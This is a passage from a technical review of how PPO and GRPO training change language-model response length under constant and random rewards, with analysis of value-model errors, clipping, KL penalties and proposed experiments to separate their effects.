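The terms cancel on average but not in every batch. Under the crude policy with a mean length of 100 tokens, a reward of −0.5 moves the logit for stopping by −0.25 after a 50-token response and by +0.25 after a 150-token one. The terms don't cancel in a batch with more short responses than long ones, so length drifts randomly during training. This drift is biased slightly upward, because lowering the logit by 0.5 raises the mean length from 100 tokens to 164, while raising it by 0.5 lowers the mean only to 61, and the average of the two is 113. A single run that ends with longer responses is therefore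 weak evidence that the optimizer systematically increases length, unless the growth is large or also appears in runs with other seeds.

### Opposite results under PPO and GRPO

Fatemi and colleagues held the reward constant by choosing problems that were too hard for the model. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with PPO on four problems from OlympiadBench, allowing responses of up to 20,000 tokens. The model never solved any of the problems, so every response earned −0.5. Responses still grew longer, and the loss fell. When they trained the same model with GRPO on four OlympiadBench problems, responses quickly shrank to fewer than 80 tokens.

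If all responses within each run earned the same reward, a reward that favours longer or shorter responses cannot explain why responses grew under PPO and collapsed in length under GRPO. The constant did differ between the runs, with a wrong answer earning −0.5 under PPO and 0 under GRPO. This matters because PPO compares the reward with a value model's prediction. Fatemi and colleagues' value model initially predicted values near zero, so a reward of −0.5 was lower than predicted, while a reward of 0 would have matched the prediction.

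The PPO reward may not have been perfectly constant either. The general scheme gave −0.5 for a wrong answer in the required box but −1 for a response with no boxed answer, and a response that hits the token limit usually has none. Wand AI's *From Prolixity to Precision* describes the rewards in this run as fixed, which would require the model to box an answer nearly every time. If some responses did hit the limit and earn −1, training would have discouraged the longest ones, so this flaw cannot explain why responses grew longer.

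### Average loss and response length

Fatemi and colleagues explain the growth under PPO with a theorem about the average loss. Before the last token, each of the value model's prediction errors is the change in the predicted reward, $\delta_t=V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$, where $V(s_t)$ is the prediction from the prompt and the text up to position $t$. At the last of $T$ tokens, the error is $R=r-V(s_{T-1})$, the actual reward minus the final prediction. A token's advantage adds its own error to all later ones, with a discount for distance:

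$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l=0}^{T-t-1}\lambda^l\,\delta_{t+l}.$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the discount and is not the KL coefficient.

The final error $R$ enters the last token's advantage in full, the one before it with a factor of $\lambda$, and so on. Over the whole response its total weight is $(1-\lambda^T)/(1-\lambda)$, which is close to 20 for a long response when $\lambda=0.95$. If the predictions hardly change from token to token, the average loss per token is

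$$L_{\text{avg}}\approx-\frac{R}{T(1-\lambda)}.$$

With $R=-0.5$, this average is 0.01 for a response of 1,000 tokens and 0.001 for one of 10,000. With $\lambda=1$, the final error counts in full at every token, so the average is 0.5 at any length.

The theorem allows predictions to change, with an error of at most $\epsilon/(1-\lambda)$, where $\epsilon$ is the largest change between neighbouring tokens. At 10,000 tokens, an error that large would outweigh the result if $\epsilon$ exceeded 0.00005. But the bound is much looser than necessary, because rises and falls in the prediction mostly cancel in the sum. The remainder depends on how the reward compares with the predictions near the start of the response, and its average still shrinks as $T$ grows.

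The formula therefore predicts the observed fall in loss, but this is weak evidence that the loss made responses longer, because dividing a fixed total by a larger $T$ gives a smaller average whatever made $T$ larger. Wand AI describes the mechanism as the model learning to "dilute" the negative reward over more tokens. But gradient descent can only change the probabilities of the tokens in a response that the program has already sampled, and can't lengthen that response.

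The loss would fall even if responses stayed the same length, because the final error shrinks as the value model's prediction approaches −0.5. When $R$ goes from −0.5 to −0.05, the average loss at 1,000 tokens falls from 0.01 to 0.001, the same drop as if responses became ten times longer. Two quantities that both change steadily during training will correlate anyway.

### The push on the end-of-response token

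Fatemi and colleagues' other theorem gives a better reason to expect longer responses, because it concerns token probabilities. They hold every token before the last one fixed and let only the probability of the end-of-response token change. Up to the clipping limit, lowering this probability reduces the loss when the advantage is negative, and raising it reduces the loss when the advantage is positive. They derive this for GRPO, but the same step applies to the last token under PPO.

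The theorem is correct for that token, but it doesn't cover the other tokens in the response. A negative advantage on an ordinary token makes that token less likely, so stopping at its position becomes slightly more likely. Han and colleagues' length mass includes both effects. Under the crude policy, they cancel on average when every token has the same advantage, as in PPO with $\lambda=1$ and a constant prediction.

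With $\lambda=0.95$, they do not cancel. The end token receives the full error $R$, but a token 20 positions earlier receives only about 36% of it. Most ordinary tokens in a long response get almost no penalty, so the drop in the end token's probability dominates. PPO then updates the policy as if a shortfall mattered less the later it came.

This account and the dilution account make different predictions under a third setting of $\lambda$. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) sets $\lambda=1-1/(\alpha T)$, which rises with response length $T$ so that the final reward reaches the first token with about the same weight at any length. At $\alpha=0.4$, that weight is $e^{-2.5}$, or about 8%. The table assumes a constant prediction and $R=-0.5$. Its last column gives the average push on the logit for stopping under the crude policy, with a mean length of 1,000 tokens and equal weight on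 every token.

| $\lambda$ | Average loss at 1,000 tokens | Average loss at 10,000 tokens | Push on stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.010 | 0.001 | −0.49 (longer) |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| $1-1/(0.4\,T)$ | 0.18 | 0.18 | −0.32 (longer) |

With the length-adaptive setting, a longer response no longer has a lower average loss, but about two thirds of the push remains. A constant-reward run with this setting would therefore distinguish the two explanations. Length should stay flat if dilution caused the growth, but still increase if the end token did. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* compares the settings only in ordinary training. A fixed $\lambda$ of 0.99 fitted the training set fastest but led to a decline on validation problems, $\lambda=1$ avoided the decline but slowed learning, and the adaptive setting gave the best compromise.

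Dividing the loss by response length in the PPO code would complicate such a test. If every response gets the same reward $r$ and its loss is divided by its own length $n$, the expected update for a baseline $b$ reduces to $(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta\mathbb{E}[1/n]$. This update favours longer responses whenever $b>r$, even at $\lambda=1$. Fatemi and colleagues' theorem divides by the response length $T$. If their code did the same, we cannot tell from their run how much of the growth came from $\lambda$ rather than the divisor.

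### How long the push can last

The pushes from $\lambda$ and the divisor both require the value model to be wrong. Once it predicts −0.5 everywhere, every prediction error is zero and PPO has nothing to learn from. A constant should be easy to learn, and Fatemi and colleagues gave the value model a learning rate of $9\times10^{-6}$, 18 times that of the policy.

They argue that the error persists, but the penalty they describe only delays learning. It keeps the value model close to its previous version, while the regression loss pulls the model towards the true return. In their account, the two balance somewhere between the true return and the model's initial value of zero. However, the previous version also changes with each update. If the penalty and the regression had equal weight, each full update would cover half of the remaining distance, and the predictions would go from 0 to −0.25,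 −0.375 and −0.44, approaching −0.5. The error would be permanent only if the penalty always pulled the model towards zero.

A temporary push toward longer responses could still have a lasting effect, because a constant reward would do nothing to shorten them again. Clipping usually starts once a token's probability has fallen by 20%. If ten successive batches each lowered the stopping probability by that much, it would fall to 11% of its original value, and the crude policy's responses would be about nine times as long.

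The error may also last longer than the simple target suggests. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) show that with $\lambda$ below 1, the value model's training targets include its own predictions. The final reward counts for less the further a position is from the end of the response, so the targets for early positions depend mainly on predictions that may be wrong. Fatemi and colleagues also used Adam, which, like AdamW, does not shrink its steps in proportion to the errors.

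PPO programs also commonly rescale the advantages in each batch to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For 1,000-token responses with a constant prediction, this gives the end token an advantage of about −9.9 whether $R$ is −0.5 or −0.005. The push would then continue until random variation in the predictions outweighed the remaining error. Rescaled advantages average zero at every length, so the theorem about the average loss would not describe Fatemi and colleagues' loss curve if their program rescaled advantages.

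Another of the paper's runs raises a further doubt. With $\lambda=1$ on four OlympiadBench problems, the returns (the value model's targets) began to overflow at around step 100, although the reward stayed at −0.5 throughout. With $\lambda=1$ and no discounting, the return is the sum of the rewards, so it should have been −0.5 at every position. Either the program had a numerical fault or something else entered the rewards, such as a KL penalty charged at each token. If something else entered the rewards, the quantity that PPO maximized was not constant, and the same could be true of the run with $\lambda=0.95$.

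### Value-model errors that shorten responses

Errors in the value model can also make responses shorter. Yuan and colleagues found this when they trained Qwen2.5-32B with PPO on competition mathematics, after fine-tuning it on a few dozen examples of long reasoning. The reward was 1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones, $\lambda$ was 0.95, and the KL coefficient was 0. They initialized the value model from a trained reward model, as is common in RLHF. Response length collapsed early in training, and accuracy fell with it.

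The checker scored only the final answer, so Yuan and colleagues looked for the cause in the advantages. A reward model learns to score complete responses and tends to score unfinished text low. When used as a value model, it therefore predicted higher rewards as the response went on. Each rise counted as a positive prediction error, and these errors added up, so early tokens had the most positive advantages.

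To correct this, the researchers trained the value model before PPO began. They sampled responses from a fixed policy and fitted the value model to the actual rewards until its loss was low. The collapse then disappeared. In tests with a limit of 8,000 tokens, accuracy on AIME was 5.6% after ordinary PPO and 29.4% with the pretrained value model. It reached 41.9% when they also used $\lambda=1$ for the value model's targets and a lower $\lambda$ for the policy.

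These runs compare two value models under the same reward rule and show that the initial value model was necessary for the collapse. They had no KL penalty that could have shortened the responses. Because the reward depended on correctness, the runs do not isolate the optimizer as a constant reward would.

Yuan and colleagues' explanation of why responses became shorter is less convincing. They say that positive advantages on early tokens make the model favour those tokens and therefore write less. But a positive advantage on an ordinary token, by itself, makes the model less likely to stop at that position. The collapse in length may instead have come from the content of the responses. If a reward model gives a lower score when a response starts to recheck an answer that looks finished, the resulting negative error would discourage checking, and responses would lose their longest part. Measuring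 the advantages on tokens that begin such a check would test this.

### Why GRPO should not move at all

GRPO has no value model that could be wrong. It subtracts the group's own mean reward, so identical rewards make every advantage zero, as *Don't Tell the Answer, Truly Guide the Reasoning During RL Rollouts* (2025) points out for a version with the length divisor and no KL penalty. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) gives a bound that separates the two possible sources of an update:

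$$\|\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}}\|\le\frac{M}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}|A_i|+\beta\,\|\nabla_\theta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\|.$$

Here $M$ is a constant, $G$ is the group size and $\beta$ is the KL coefficient. With equal rewards, the first term is zero. If there is also no KL penalty, the loss has no gradient and training does not change the policy, apart from any weight decay. Response length would then stay flat whether the loss was divided by each response's own length, the batch's token count or a constant, because the quantity being divided is zero. Such a run therefore cannot show that GRPO's length divisor is free of the bias that Liu, Chen and colleagues described.

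With a KL penalty, the second term remains, and Fatemi and colleagues suggest that it caused the collapse to fewer than 80 tokens because short responses incur a smaller penalty. This is hard to reconcile with the start of training, when the policy is identical to the reference model and the KL divergence and its gradient are therefore zero at every length. Something else must have moved the policy away from the reference model before the penalty could affect length.

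A KL penalty should also have counteracted the collapse. Suppose the reference model finished within 80 tokens in one response out of a million. A policy that always did so would have a KL divergence from the reference model of at least $\ln(1{,}000{,}000)$, or 13.8, and returning to the reference model's long responses would reduce it to zero. The original GRPO formula also divides the KL term by response length, so a short response does not receive a smaller penalty for the same deviation per token.

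The explanation would work better if the code subtracted the penalty from each response's reward before computing advantages. Suppose the penalty were 0.001 for a short response and 0.003 for a long one. After GRPO divided by the group's standard deviation, even this small difference would become an advantage of +1 for the short response and −1 for the long one. Numerical differences between the sampling and training programs could produce such penalties even before the policy had changed. But once the penalties were subtracted, the responses would no longer have the same reward.

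A lucky correct answer could also have started the collapse. In a group of eight, a single correct response gets an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38. If the lucky response was a short guess, GRPO would reinforce each of its tokens especially strongly, because it divides by response length.

Another run by Fatemi and colleagues gives the KL explanation little support. They trained the same model with GRPO on eight MATH problems until it solved all of them consistently, after which every response earned a reward of 1 and the advantages were zero. On test problems, length and accuracy fluctuated in the second half of training, but responses did not shrink to a few dozen tokens. If the KL penalty alone shortened responses, it should have done so here too.

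### Constant-reward designs that could separate the causes

No other team appears to have published a run in which a language model received the same reward throughout, or a reply that tests Fatemi and colleagues' PPO theorem. The closest work under GRPO is *NGRPO* (2025), which adds an imaginary response with the highest possible reward when it computes a group's baseline. In a group of eight wrong answers scored 0, this raises the mean to 0.11, so all eight get negative advantages. Because the imaginary response does not adapt to the policy's failures as a PPO value model does, the negative signal does not fade.

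Response length on test problems fell at first and then levelled off under *NGRPO*, but kept falling under GRPO, DAPO and PPO. Persistent negative advantages in groups of wrong answers therefore did not cause runaway growth in length. They may have slowed the decline, but NGRPO also leaves out groups where every answer is correct, so the comparison does not isolate their effect.

A similar offset could make a constant-reward run useful for studying GRPO's divisor. If an experimenter gave every response a reward of 0 and subtracted a fixed baseline of 0.1, every advantage would be negative and the loss would have a gradient. The updates would cancel on average if all tokens had equal weight, but would favour longer responses if each response's loss were divided by its own length. Two such runs that differed only in the divisor would test for the bias Liu, Chen and colleagues described, without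 any effect from correctness.

The simplest test for PPO is to change the constant. If the value model starts near zero, a reward of −0.5 should lengthen responses, a reward of 0 should not change their length, and a reward of +0.5 should shorten them. Growth under all three would point to a cause other than the initial prediction error. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) shows that adding a constant to the reward strongly affected how well PPO agents learned to defend computer networks, even though it does not change which policy is best. In a standard implementation, the value and policy updates shared one limit on gradient size, so large errors in the value model shrank the policy's updates. Experiments that vary the constant in language model training would need separate limits. Otherwise, responses might change less under one constant only because the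 policy learned more slowly.

Even a clear result from these runs would not show how much the same errors lengthen responses in ordinary training. Fatemi and colleagues argue that unsolvable problems dominate many training sets and so produce a general tendency towards longer outputs. But a value model that has learned the average reward makes errors in both directions. Suppose half of the problems always receive −0.5, the other half always receive +1, and the value model predicts 0.25 for all of them. The final errors are then −0.75 and +0.75. In the crude policy, which has one stopping probability for every prompt, their effects on the end token's probability cancel. A real model can tell many hard problems from easy ones, so it could write more on hard problems and less on easy ones with little change in average length. These errors would raise average length only if the value model kept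 predicting rewards that were too high overall, or if its errors affected failed responses more strongly than successful ones.

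## Giving rewards at random

GRPO learns nothing from a constant reward, because every advantage in a group is zero. With random rewards, a program gives each response a 1 or 0 by chance, without reading it, so nearly every group contains responses above and below its mean reward. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculate that with a fair coin and groups of 16, the advantages have an average size of 0.967. For a real problem that the model solves once in 16 attempts, the average size is only 0.48. Random rewards therefore change the weights, but the advantages carry no information about the responses, including their length.

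### Why the updates cancel on average

Let $w(n)$ again be the weight that a loss gives every token in a response of $n$ tokens. On the first update after sampling, a response with advantage $A$ contributes on average

$$\mathbb{E}\big[A\,w(n)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\mathbb{E}[A]\;\mathbb{E}\big[w(n)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=0.$$

The expectation splits into a product because the coin toss does not depend on the response. The first factor is zero because advantages sum to zero within a group and each response in the group has the same chance of a reward. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) derive the same result in *Spurious Rewards* for a loss with the length divisor.

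The second factor can be nonzero. With GRPO's $w=1/n$, a fixed negative advantage would make it push responses to be longer, but random rewards multiply it by an average advantage of zero. So even if length stays flat on average in a random-reward run, the divisor $n$ could still cause the bias that Liu, Chen and colleagues described.

Suppose the crude policy has a mean length of 100 tokens and produces a group of two responses, of 50 and 150 tokens. The loss with the length divisor changes the logit for stopping by +0.013 if only the short response is randomly rewarded, and by −0.013 if only the long one is. With equal token weights, the changes are +1 and −1. In both cases the two changes cancel, although the divisor treats the two responses very differently.

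A random-reward run tests for several effects that can still change length in practice. The rewards come from a finite series of coin tosses, which may favour long responses for a while, and nothing reverses the change afterwards. Clipping can also affect length because it discards some updates and keeps others. If training makes several passes over the same responses, the policy has already moved towards those that happened to get high rewards by the second pass. The probability ratios in the gradient then depend on the advantages, so the expected gradient can't be split into separate expectations for the two. Length also responds asymmetrically to changes in the weights, so even symmetric drift in the weights raises average length, as it does under a constant reward.

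### Accuracy gains from random rewards

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on DeepScaleR, a set of mathematics problems, and changed only the reward between runs. They sampled 16 responses per problem and used no KL penalty. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a test set of 500 competition problems. After 300 steps, accuracy rose by 29.1 percentage points with true rewards and by 21.4 with random ones.

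Accuracy rose by 15 to 20 points whether a response's chance of being rewarded was 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 or 0.001, though at different speeds. At 0.001, only about 1.6% of groups contain a rewarded response, and the others contribute no gradient. When the chance was zero, the model did not change, as expected with a constant reward.

Llama3 models and OLMo2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, often gained nothing from random rewards or got worse. Shao and colleagues attribute part of the difference between these models and Qwen2.5-Math-7B to how the Qwen model already answered math problems before this training. In 65% of its MATH-500 responses, it wrote Python code and then generated the program's output itself, because it couldn't run code. During training with random rewards, that share eventually rose to 95.6%.

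Before training, responses with code were correct 60.9% of the time, and those without it 28.0%. If both rates had stayed fixed, the shift toward code would have raised accuracy to about 59.5%, which accounts for 10 of the 21.4 points gained. This split is rough, because the model may have used code on easier problems. But an experiment without any training also suggests that using code helps. When the researchers forced the model to begin by announcing that it would use Python, accuracy rose to 64.4%. The same opening lowered Llama3.2-3B-Instruct's accuracy by 28.6 points.

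The main results of the best-known random-reward experiment track accuracy, the frequency of code and token probabilities. They include no curve of response length, so they don't show whether responses got longer or shorter.

### How a change of style changes length

A model that switches from prose to code may write more or fewer tokens without any pressure on length. If $f$ is the share of responses with code, and the average length of each kind stays fixed, the overall mean changes by

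$$\Delta L=\Delta f\,(L_{\text{code}}-L_{\text{prose}}).$$

In the random-reward run, $\Delta f$ was about 0.31. If responses with code averaged 300 tokens and those without averaged 500 (both figures are invented), the mean would fall from 370 to 309. If the two averages were swapped, the mean would rise by 61 tokens. In both cases, the average length of each kind of response would stay the same, as would the model's tendency to stop within each style.

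Such a shift can start with very few tokens. The opening sentences often determine whether a response uses code or prose, so rewarding one opening several times by chance can change everything that follows. Shao and colleagues found that training could also easily make the model repeat itself less, which directly shortens its responses.

Another of their runs could show how response style affects length. They rewarded a response only if it contained the word "python", and within 20 steps more than 99% of the responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B used code. This reward does not depend directly on length, although a longer response has slightly more chances to include the word. Comparing response lengths before and after those 20 steps would show roughly how many tokens the switch to code adds or removes. In a random-reward run, reporting lengths separately for code and prose would also show this,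 provided that the model did not change which problems it solved with code.

### The case for clipping

Shao and colleagues explain the gains by clipping. Let $\rho$ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the program sampled the response, and let $\epsilon$ be the clipping limit, 0.2 in their runs. As in GSPO, a positive advantage stops counting above $1+\epsilon$ and a negative one below $1-\epsilon$. Averaged over the coin tosses, the update for the token is

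$$\mu\times\begin{cases}\;\;\nabla_\theta\rho, & \rho<1-\epsilon,\\ \;\;0, & 1-\epsilon<\rho<1+\epsilon,\\ -\nabla_\theta\rho, & \rho>1+\epsilon,\end{cases}$$

where $\mu$ is half the average size of the advantage, or about 0.48 in a group of 16. Clipping thus pulls a token back when it has strayed too far in either direction.

Clipping affects likely and rare tokens differently. A likely token can never reach the upper limit, so clipping can only raise its probability, while a rare token reaches the limit after a small rise. Shao and colleagues infer that clipping strengthens whatever the model already tends to do, which for Qwen2.5-Math-7B includes writing code.

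The same reasoning applies to length, because the end-of-response token is rare at most positions. Suppose chance drives its probability to the upper limit in one batch and to the lower limit in the next. The two changes multiply the probability by $1.2\times0.8=0.96$, so the model becomes slightly less likely to stop and responses get longer. With the wider upper limit of 1.28 that some developers use, the product is $1.28\times0.8=1.024$ and responses get slightly shorter. Real token probabilities will not alternate this regularly, but two random-reward runs, one with each upper limit, would test whether clipping affects length in this way. No such test appears to have been published.

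To test whether clipping explained the rise in accuracy, the researchers removed it in three ways. They switched it off in the loss, enlarged the mini-batch to cover all sampled responses, or sampled fewer responses to match the mini-batch. The last two methods leave one update per batch, so clipping never takes effect. With clipping, the model used code more often and its accuracy rose by about 21 points, but the researchers found no robust gain in accuracy within 650 steps when they removed it.

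Switching off clipping in the loss is the cleanest of the three changes, since the other two also alter the number of responses per update or per batch. Chance is a larger problem, because the researchers report that runs without clipping varied greatly between seeds and that some improved considerably. A few runs without a gain therefore cannot establish that clipping is necessary. In the abstract of their February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues still attribute the effect to a clipping bias that amplifies existing behaviour.

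### Results that conflict with the clipping account

In 2025, Oertell, Zhan and colleagues used random rewards to compare four algorithms, RLOO, REBEL, PPO and GRPO, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH. RLOO and REBEL follow the gradient of the expected reward closely. RLOO subtracts from each reward the mean reward of the other responses to the same prompt. REBEL fits the policy by regression so that the difference between two responses' changes in log-probability matches the difference in their rewards.

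RLOO and REBEL improved performance only with true rewards, and performance stayed flat with random ones. PPO and GRPO could raise or lower performance considerably even with random rewards. GRPO improved the model on one seed and made it worse on another. Oertell and colleagues attribute these changes to heuristics such as clipping and normalization, but opposite results on two seeds look more like random drift than a bias with a fixed direction.

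In a simpler experiment that supports the idea of a bias, they replaced the language model with a choice between two actions that were equally good on average. GRPO came to favour whichever action had been more likely at the start, but REINFORCE, the plain policy gradient, did not. If the same bias affects the choice between stopping and continuing, it would lengthen responses, because continuing is the more likely action at nearly every position. However, the language model results concern reasoning performance, and the published summary does not report whether length changed.

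Chen and colleagues repeated Shao and colleagues' random-reward experiment with nearly the same settings, including the same model and data, 16 responses per problem, a clipping limit of 0.2 and no KL penalty. They ran several trials with clipping and several without. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it, the opposite of what the clipping account predicts. Clipping affected about 0.1% of tokens on average and never more than 0.2%.

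That clipping rate is too coarse to settle the question for length, because each finished response has exactly one end-of-response token. If responses average 500 tokens, these end tokens make up 0.2% of the total, so a clipping rate of 0.2% could mean that all of them were clipped or that none were. An experimenter studying length would have to record clipping on the end tokens separately.

Chen and colleagues also calculate that for a typical response the unclipped part of the objective is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, and conclude that clipping provides no meaningful learning signal. But the unclipped part is random, so it tends to cancel over many responses, and its sum over $N$ responses grows only like $\sqrt{N}$. The sum of a correction that always points the same way grows like $N$. Even if that correction were one seventeenth as large, its sum would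 match that of the unclipped part after about $17^2$, or roughly 290, responses, which is within the first few updates. The calculation gives an upper limit on the correction but does not show how consistent it is, so it cannot rule out an effect from clipping. Their repeated runs are better evidence against the clipping account.

### What the gains say about drift

The gains in these trials were not confined to Qwen models. DeepSeek's distilled version of Llama-3.1-8B went from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random rewards without clipping, before its gradients exploded at around step 150. Chen and colleagues suggest that strong models benefit because random rewards do them less damage. They measure damage by how much advantage the correct responses lose compared with true rewards. If $n_c$ of $G$ responses are correct, the expected loss is

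$$\frac{n_c\,(G-n_c)}{G},$$

with a variance one quarter as large.

This formula explains less than they claim. The expected loss equals the entire advantage that true rewards would give correct responses, so random rewards give them no advantage on average. The expected loss is also the same whether 2 or 14 of 16 responses are correct. The variance does explain why accuracy fluctuates less for a model that is nearly always right, but without an average advantage for correct responses, any improvement must have some other cause.

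The formula is more useful for length, with "long" in place of "correct". It then describes how much random rewards favour long responses in one group. The average is zero, and the variance is largest when half of the responses are long. If 8 of 16 responses are long, the variance is 1, so the long responses as a whole end up ahead or behind by about one reward by chance. A model whose responses to the same prompt vary widely in length should therefore drift more in length than one whose responses are all similar in length.

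### Entropy is not a measure of length

Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability over possible choices. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. A first-order estimate predicts no change, because random advantages are uncorrelated with the probabilities of the responses. They therefore derive the next term, which is proportional to the square of the step size. With two possible actions, this term lowers entropy on average if both probabilities are between 0.176 and 0.824, and raises it if they are further apart.

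At most positions, the model is nearly certain whether to stop, so random updates without clipping should tend to increase the entropy of that choice. This increase does not show whether responses get longer or shorter. In the crude policy, moving the stopping logit up or down by 0.5 with equal chance raises the average entropy of the choice from 0.056 to 0.060 (in natural-log units) and the average stopping probability from 1% to 1.12%. The average length also rises, because expected length is the inverse of the stopping probability, and a probability and its inverse can both rise on average.

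The level at which researchers measure entropy matters too. Chen and colleagues define it over whole responses, but training programs often log it per token. If the crude policy's stopping probability falls from 1% to 0.5%, mean length doubles. Entropy per token falls from 0.056 to 0.031, while entropy over the whole response rises from 5.6 to 6.3. A falling entropy curve could therefore accompany longer or shorter responses. The paper's main text plots entropy, accuracy and the clipping rate, but not response length.

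### Memorized problems and the starting model

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, propose that random rewards helped Qwen models recall test problems from their pretraining data. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed the remaining text word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the unfinished problems correctly. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, the Qwen model completed none word for word and answered 2.0% correctly.

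They then generated new arithmetic problems, called RandomCalculation, which no model could have seen. True rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems, while random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain. The researchers also found that the official chat template, the standard wrapper around a user's question, greatly lowered the base model's accuracy on MATH-500. Much of the apparent gain from training only restored the accuracy the model had without the template.

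Both effects could change length. A model that recites a stored solution will write about as many tokens as that solution has, and a model that recovers from an unfamiliar template may stop rambling. Wu and colleagues compare accuracy and the similarity of responses before and after training, and their main findings do not include length. Responses from before and after training overlapped more on MATH-500 than on RandomCalculation, but even responses with very similar wording could have longer or shorter endings.

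Memorization does not explain every gain. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained checkpoints of OLMo-2 with random rewards and tested them on synthetic arithmetic problems. They compared a checkpoint from the end of pretraining with one from early in the next stage, which added more task-focused data. Each checkpoint supplied a fixed set of responses, and the researchers trained both checkpoints on each set with identical random rewards. The table gives results after 500 updates, with 16 runs per row.

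| Source of responses | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy before | Highest accuracy after | Mean gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 9.5% | 0.6 |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 80.0% | 4.5 |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 14.0% | 2.9 |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 57.0% | 13.7 |

The later checkpoint gained more from identical training data, so response quality cannot be the whole explanation. The prompt also mattered. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens and ran 32 seeds per condition. Accuracy rose from 20.5% to as high as 68.5% when the prompt kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, but stayed between 14.5% and 23% in every evaluation when the prompt contained only random tokens.

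This design would suit a study of length better than ordinary training does. Because the responses are fixed, both checkpoints train on the same lengths, so any difference in how long they write afterwards must come from the checkpoints themselves. Mao and colleagues report accuracy for these experiments but not response length. None of the studies of fully random rewards presents length as a main result, so their evidence about the optimizer's effect on length is indirect.

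### Rewards that are only partly random

Checkers make mistakes, so ordinary training also contains some random reward. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of such errors. If a checker accepts wrong answers at rate $\rho^+$ and rejects correct ones at rate $\rho^-$, and its errors are otherwise random, the difference in expected reward between correct and wrong answers shrinks by the factor

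$$J=1-\rho^+-\rho^-.$$

A reward assigned by a fair coin flip has $\rho^+=\rho^-=0.5$, so $J=0$, and theory predicts drift. When $J$ is above zero, the model still learns in the right direction, but more slowly.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* directly compares response lengths under clean and noisy rewards. The researchers trained Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B on short Python problems with unit tests, using GRPO with each response's own length as the divisor. In the noisy condition, a program had a 10% chance of flipping the test results of all 16 responses to a prompt. Median length fell along similar curves in both conditions. The researchers caution that this does not show that noise has no effect on length.

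Their caution is justified, because flipping 10% of groups has a small effect. Flipping a whole group's rewards reverses its advantages, so a flipping probability of $p$ reduces the average advantage from $A$ to $(1-2p)A$. At 10%, that is 80% of its original size. If the reward alone had shortened the responses, flipping would have slowed the shortening by only about a fifth, which would be hard to see with three to six seeds per condition.

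The program also left unchanged the −0.25 reward for responses without a code block, whatever happened to the test results. Early in training, many responses ran out of tokens before producing code, so this penalty discouraged long responses equally in both conditions. It may explain much of the similarity between the curves.

Training at a wider range of noise levels could separate the two causes of length change. Any pressure on length from the test results should shrink in proportion to $1-2p$ and vanish at 50% noise. The effect of clipping should remain, because it depends on the size of the advantages, which a flip does not change. An experimenter could plot the early change in length against $1-2p$ and use the value at zero to estimate the optimizer's effect without information from the tests. The experimenter would also have to flip or remove the format penalty. *An Imperfect Verifier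 is Good Enough* trained models at eight noise levels up to 50%, but its length comparison for these two models covers only the 10% level.

### How many runs it takes

A single run with random rewards, like one with a constant reward, is weak evidence about how training affects length, even if its length curve is smooth. Each checkpoint starts from the weights of the previous one, so a chance change in length early in the run persists, and a hundred measurements from one run are not a hundred independent results. Measuring how much length varies by chance requires separate runs, each with new random rewards.

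If responses are equally likely to end up longer or shorter by chance, the probability that six runs all change in the same direction is 1 in 32. For five runs it is 1 in 16, which is above the usual 5% threshold. This simple test therefore needs at least six runs, and with six, all must change in the same direction. Smaller effects need more runs. The table gives the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting a systematic change at the 5% level, assuming that changes in the logarithm of length follow a normal distribution.

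| Systematic change, relative to the standard deviation between runs | Runs to show a change under one setting | Runs per setting to show a difference between two |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 10 | 17 |
| Half | 34 | 64 |
| A quarter | 128 | 253 |

Using the logarithm of length avoids the upward bias that symmetric drift produces in average length. No study of fully random rewards reports the standard deviation of length between runs, so researchers would have to estimate it from a pilot study.

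Results for accuracy suggest that the spread between runs can be very large. When the later OLMo-2 checkpoint trained on the earlier one's responses, the mean gain over 16 runs was 4.5 points, but the best run gained 66.5, so the other 15 gained only about 0.4 points on average. These figures imply a standard deviation of at least 16.5 points, so the mean gain is barely larger than its standard error of 4.1. Reliably detecting an effect this small relative to the standard deviation would take more than 100 runs.

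The noisy runs in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* support the same conclusion. With clean rewards, the late validation score had a standard deviation of 0.014 over four seeds. When the program flipped the rewards for half of the groups, the standard deviation was 0.339, about 24 times as large. The mean score fell by 53.5 points, but the 95% confidence interval for the change just included zero.

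Pairing runs that have opposite rewards could reduce the number of runs needed to average out the effects of random rewards. An experimenter would store a set of responses and train on them twice from the same starting weights, first with random rewards and then with every reward flipped. The advantages in the second run have the opposite sign, so the random effects on length cancel to first order when the two runs are averaged. Any remaining change in length comes from clipping, from opposite weight changes affecting length by different amounts, or from another higher-order effect. The cancellation weakens as the two policies move apart, so the method works best for short runs with small steps.

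## Keeping the reward rule and loss fixed while changing the problems

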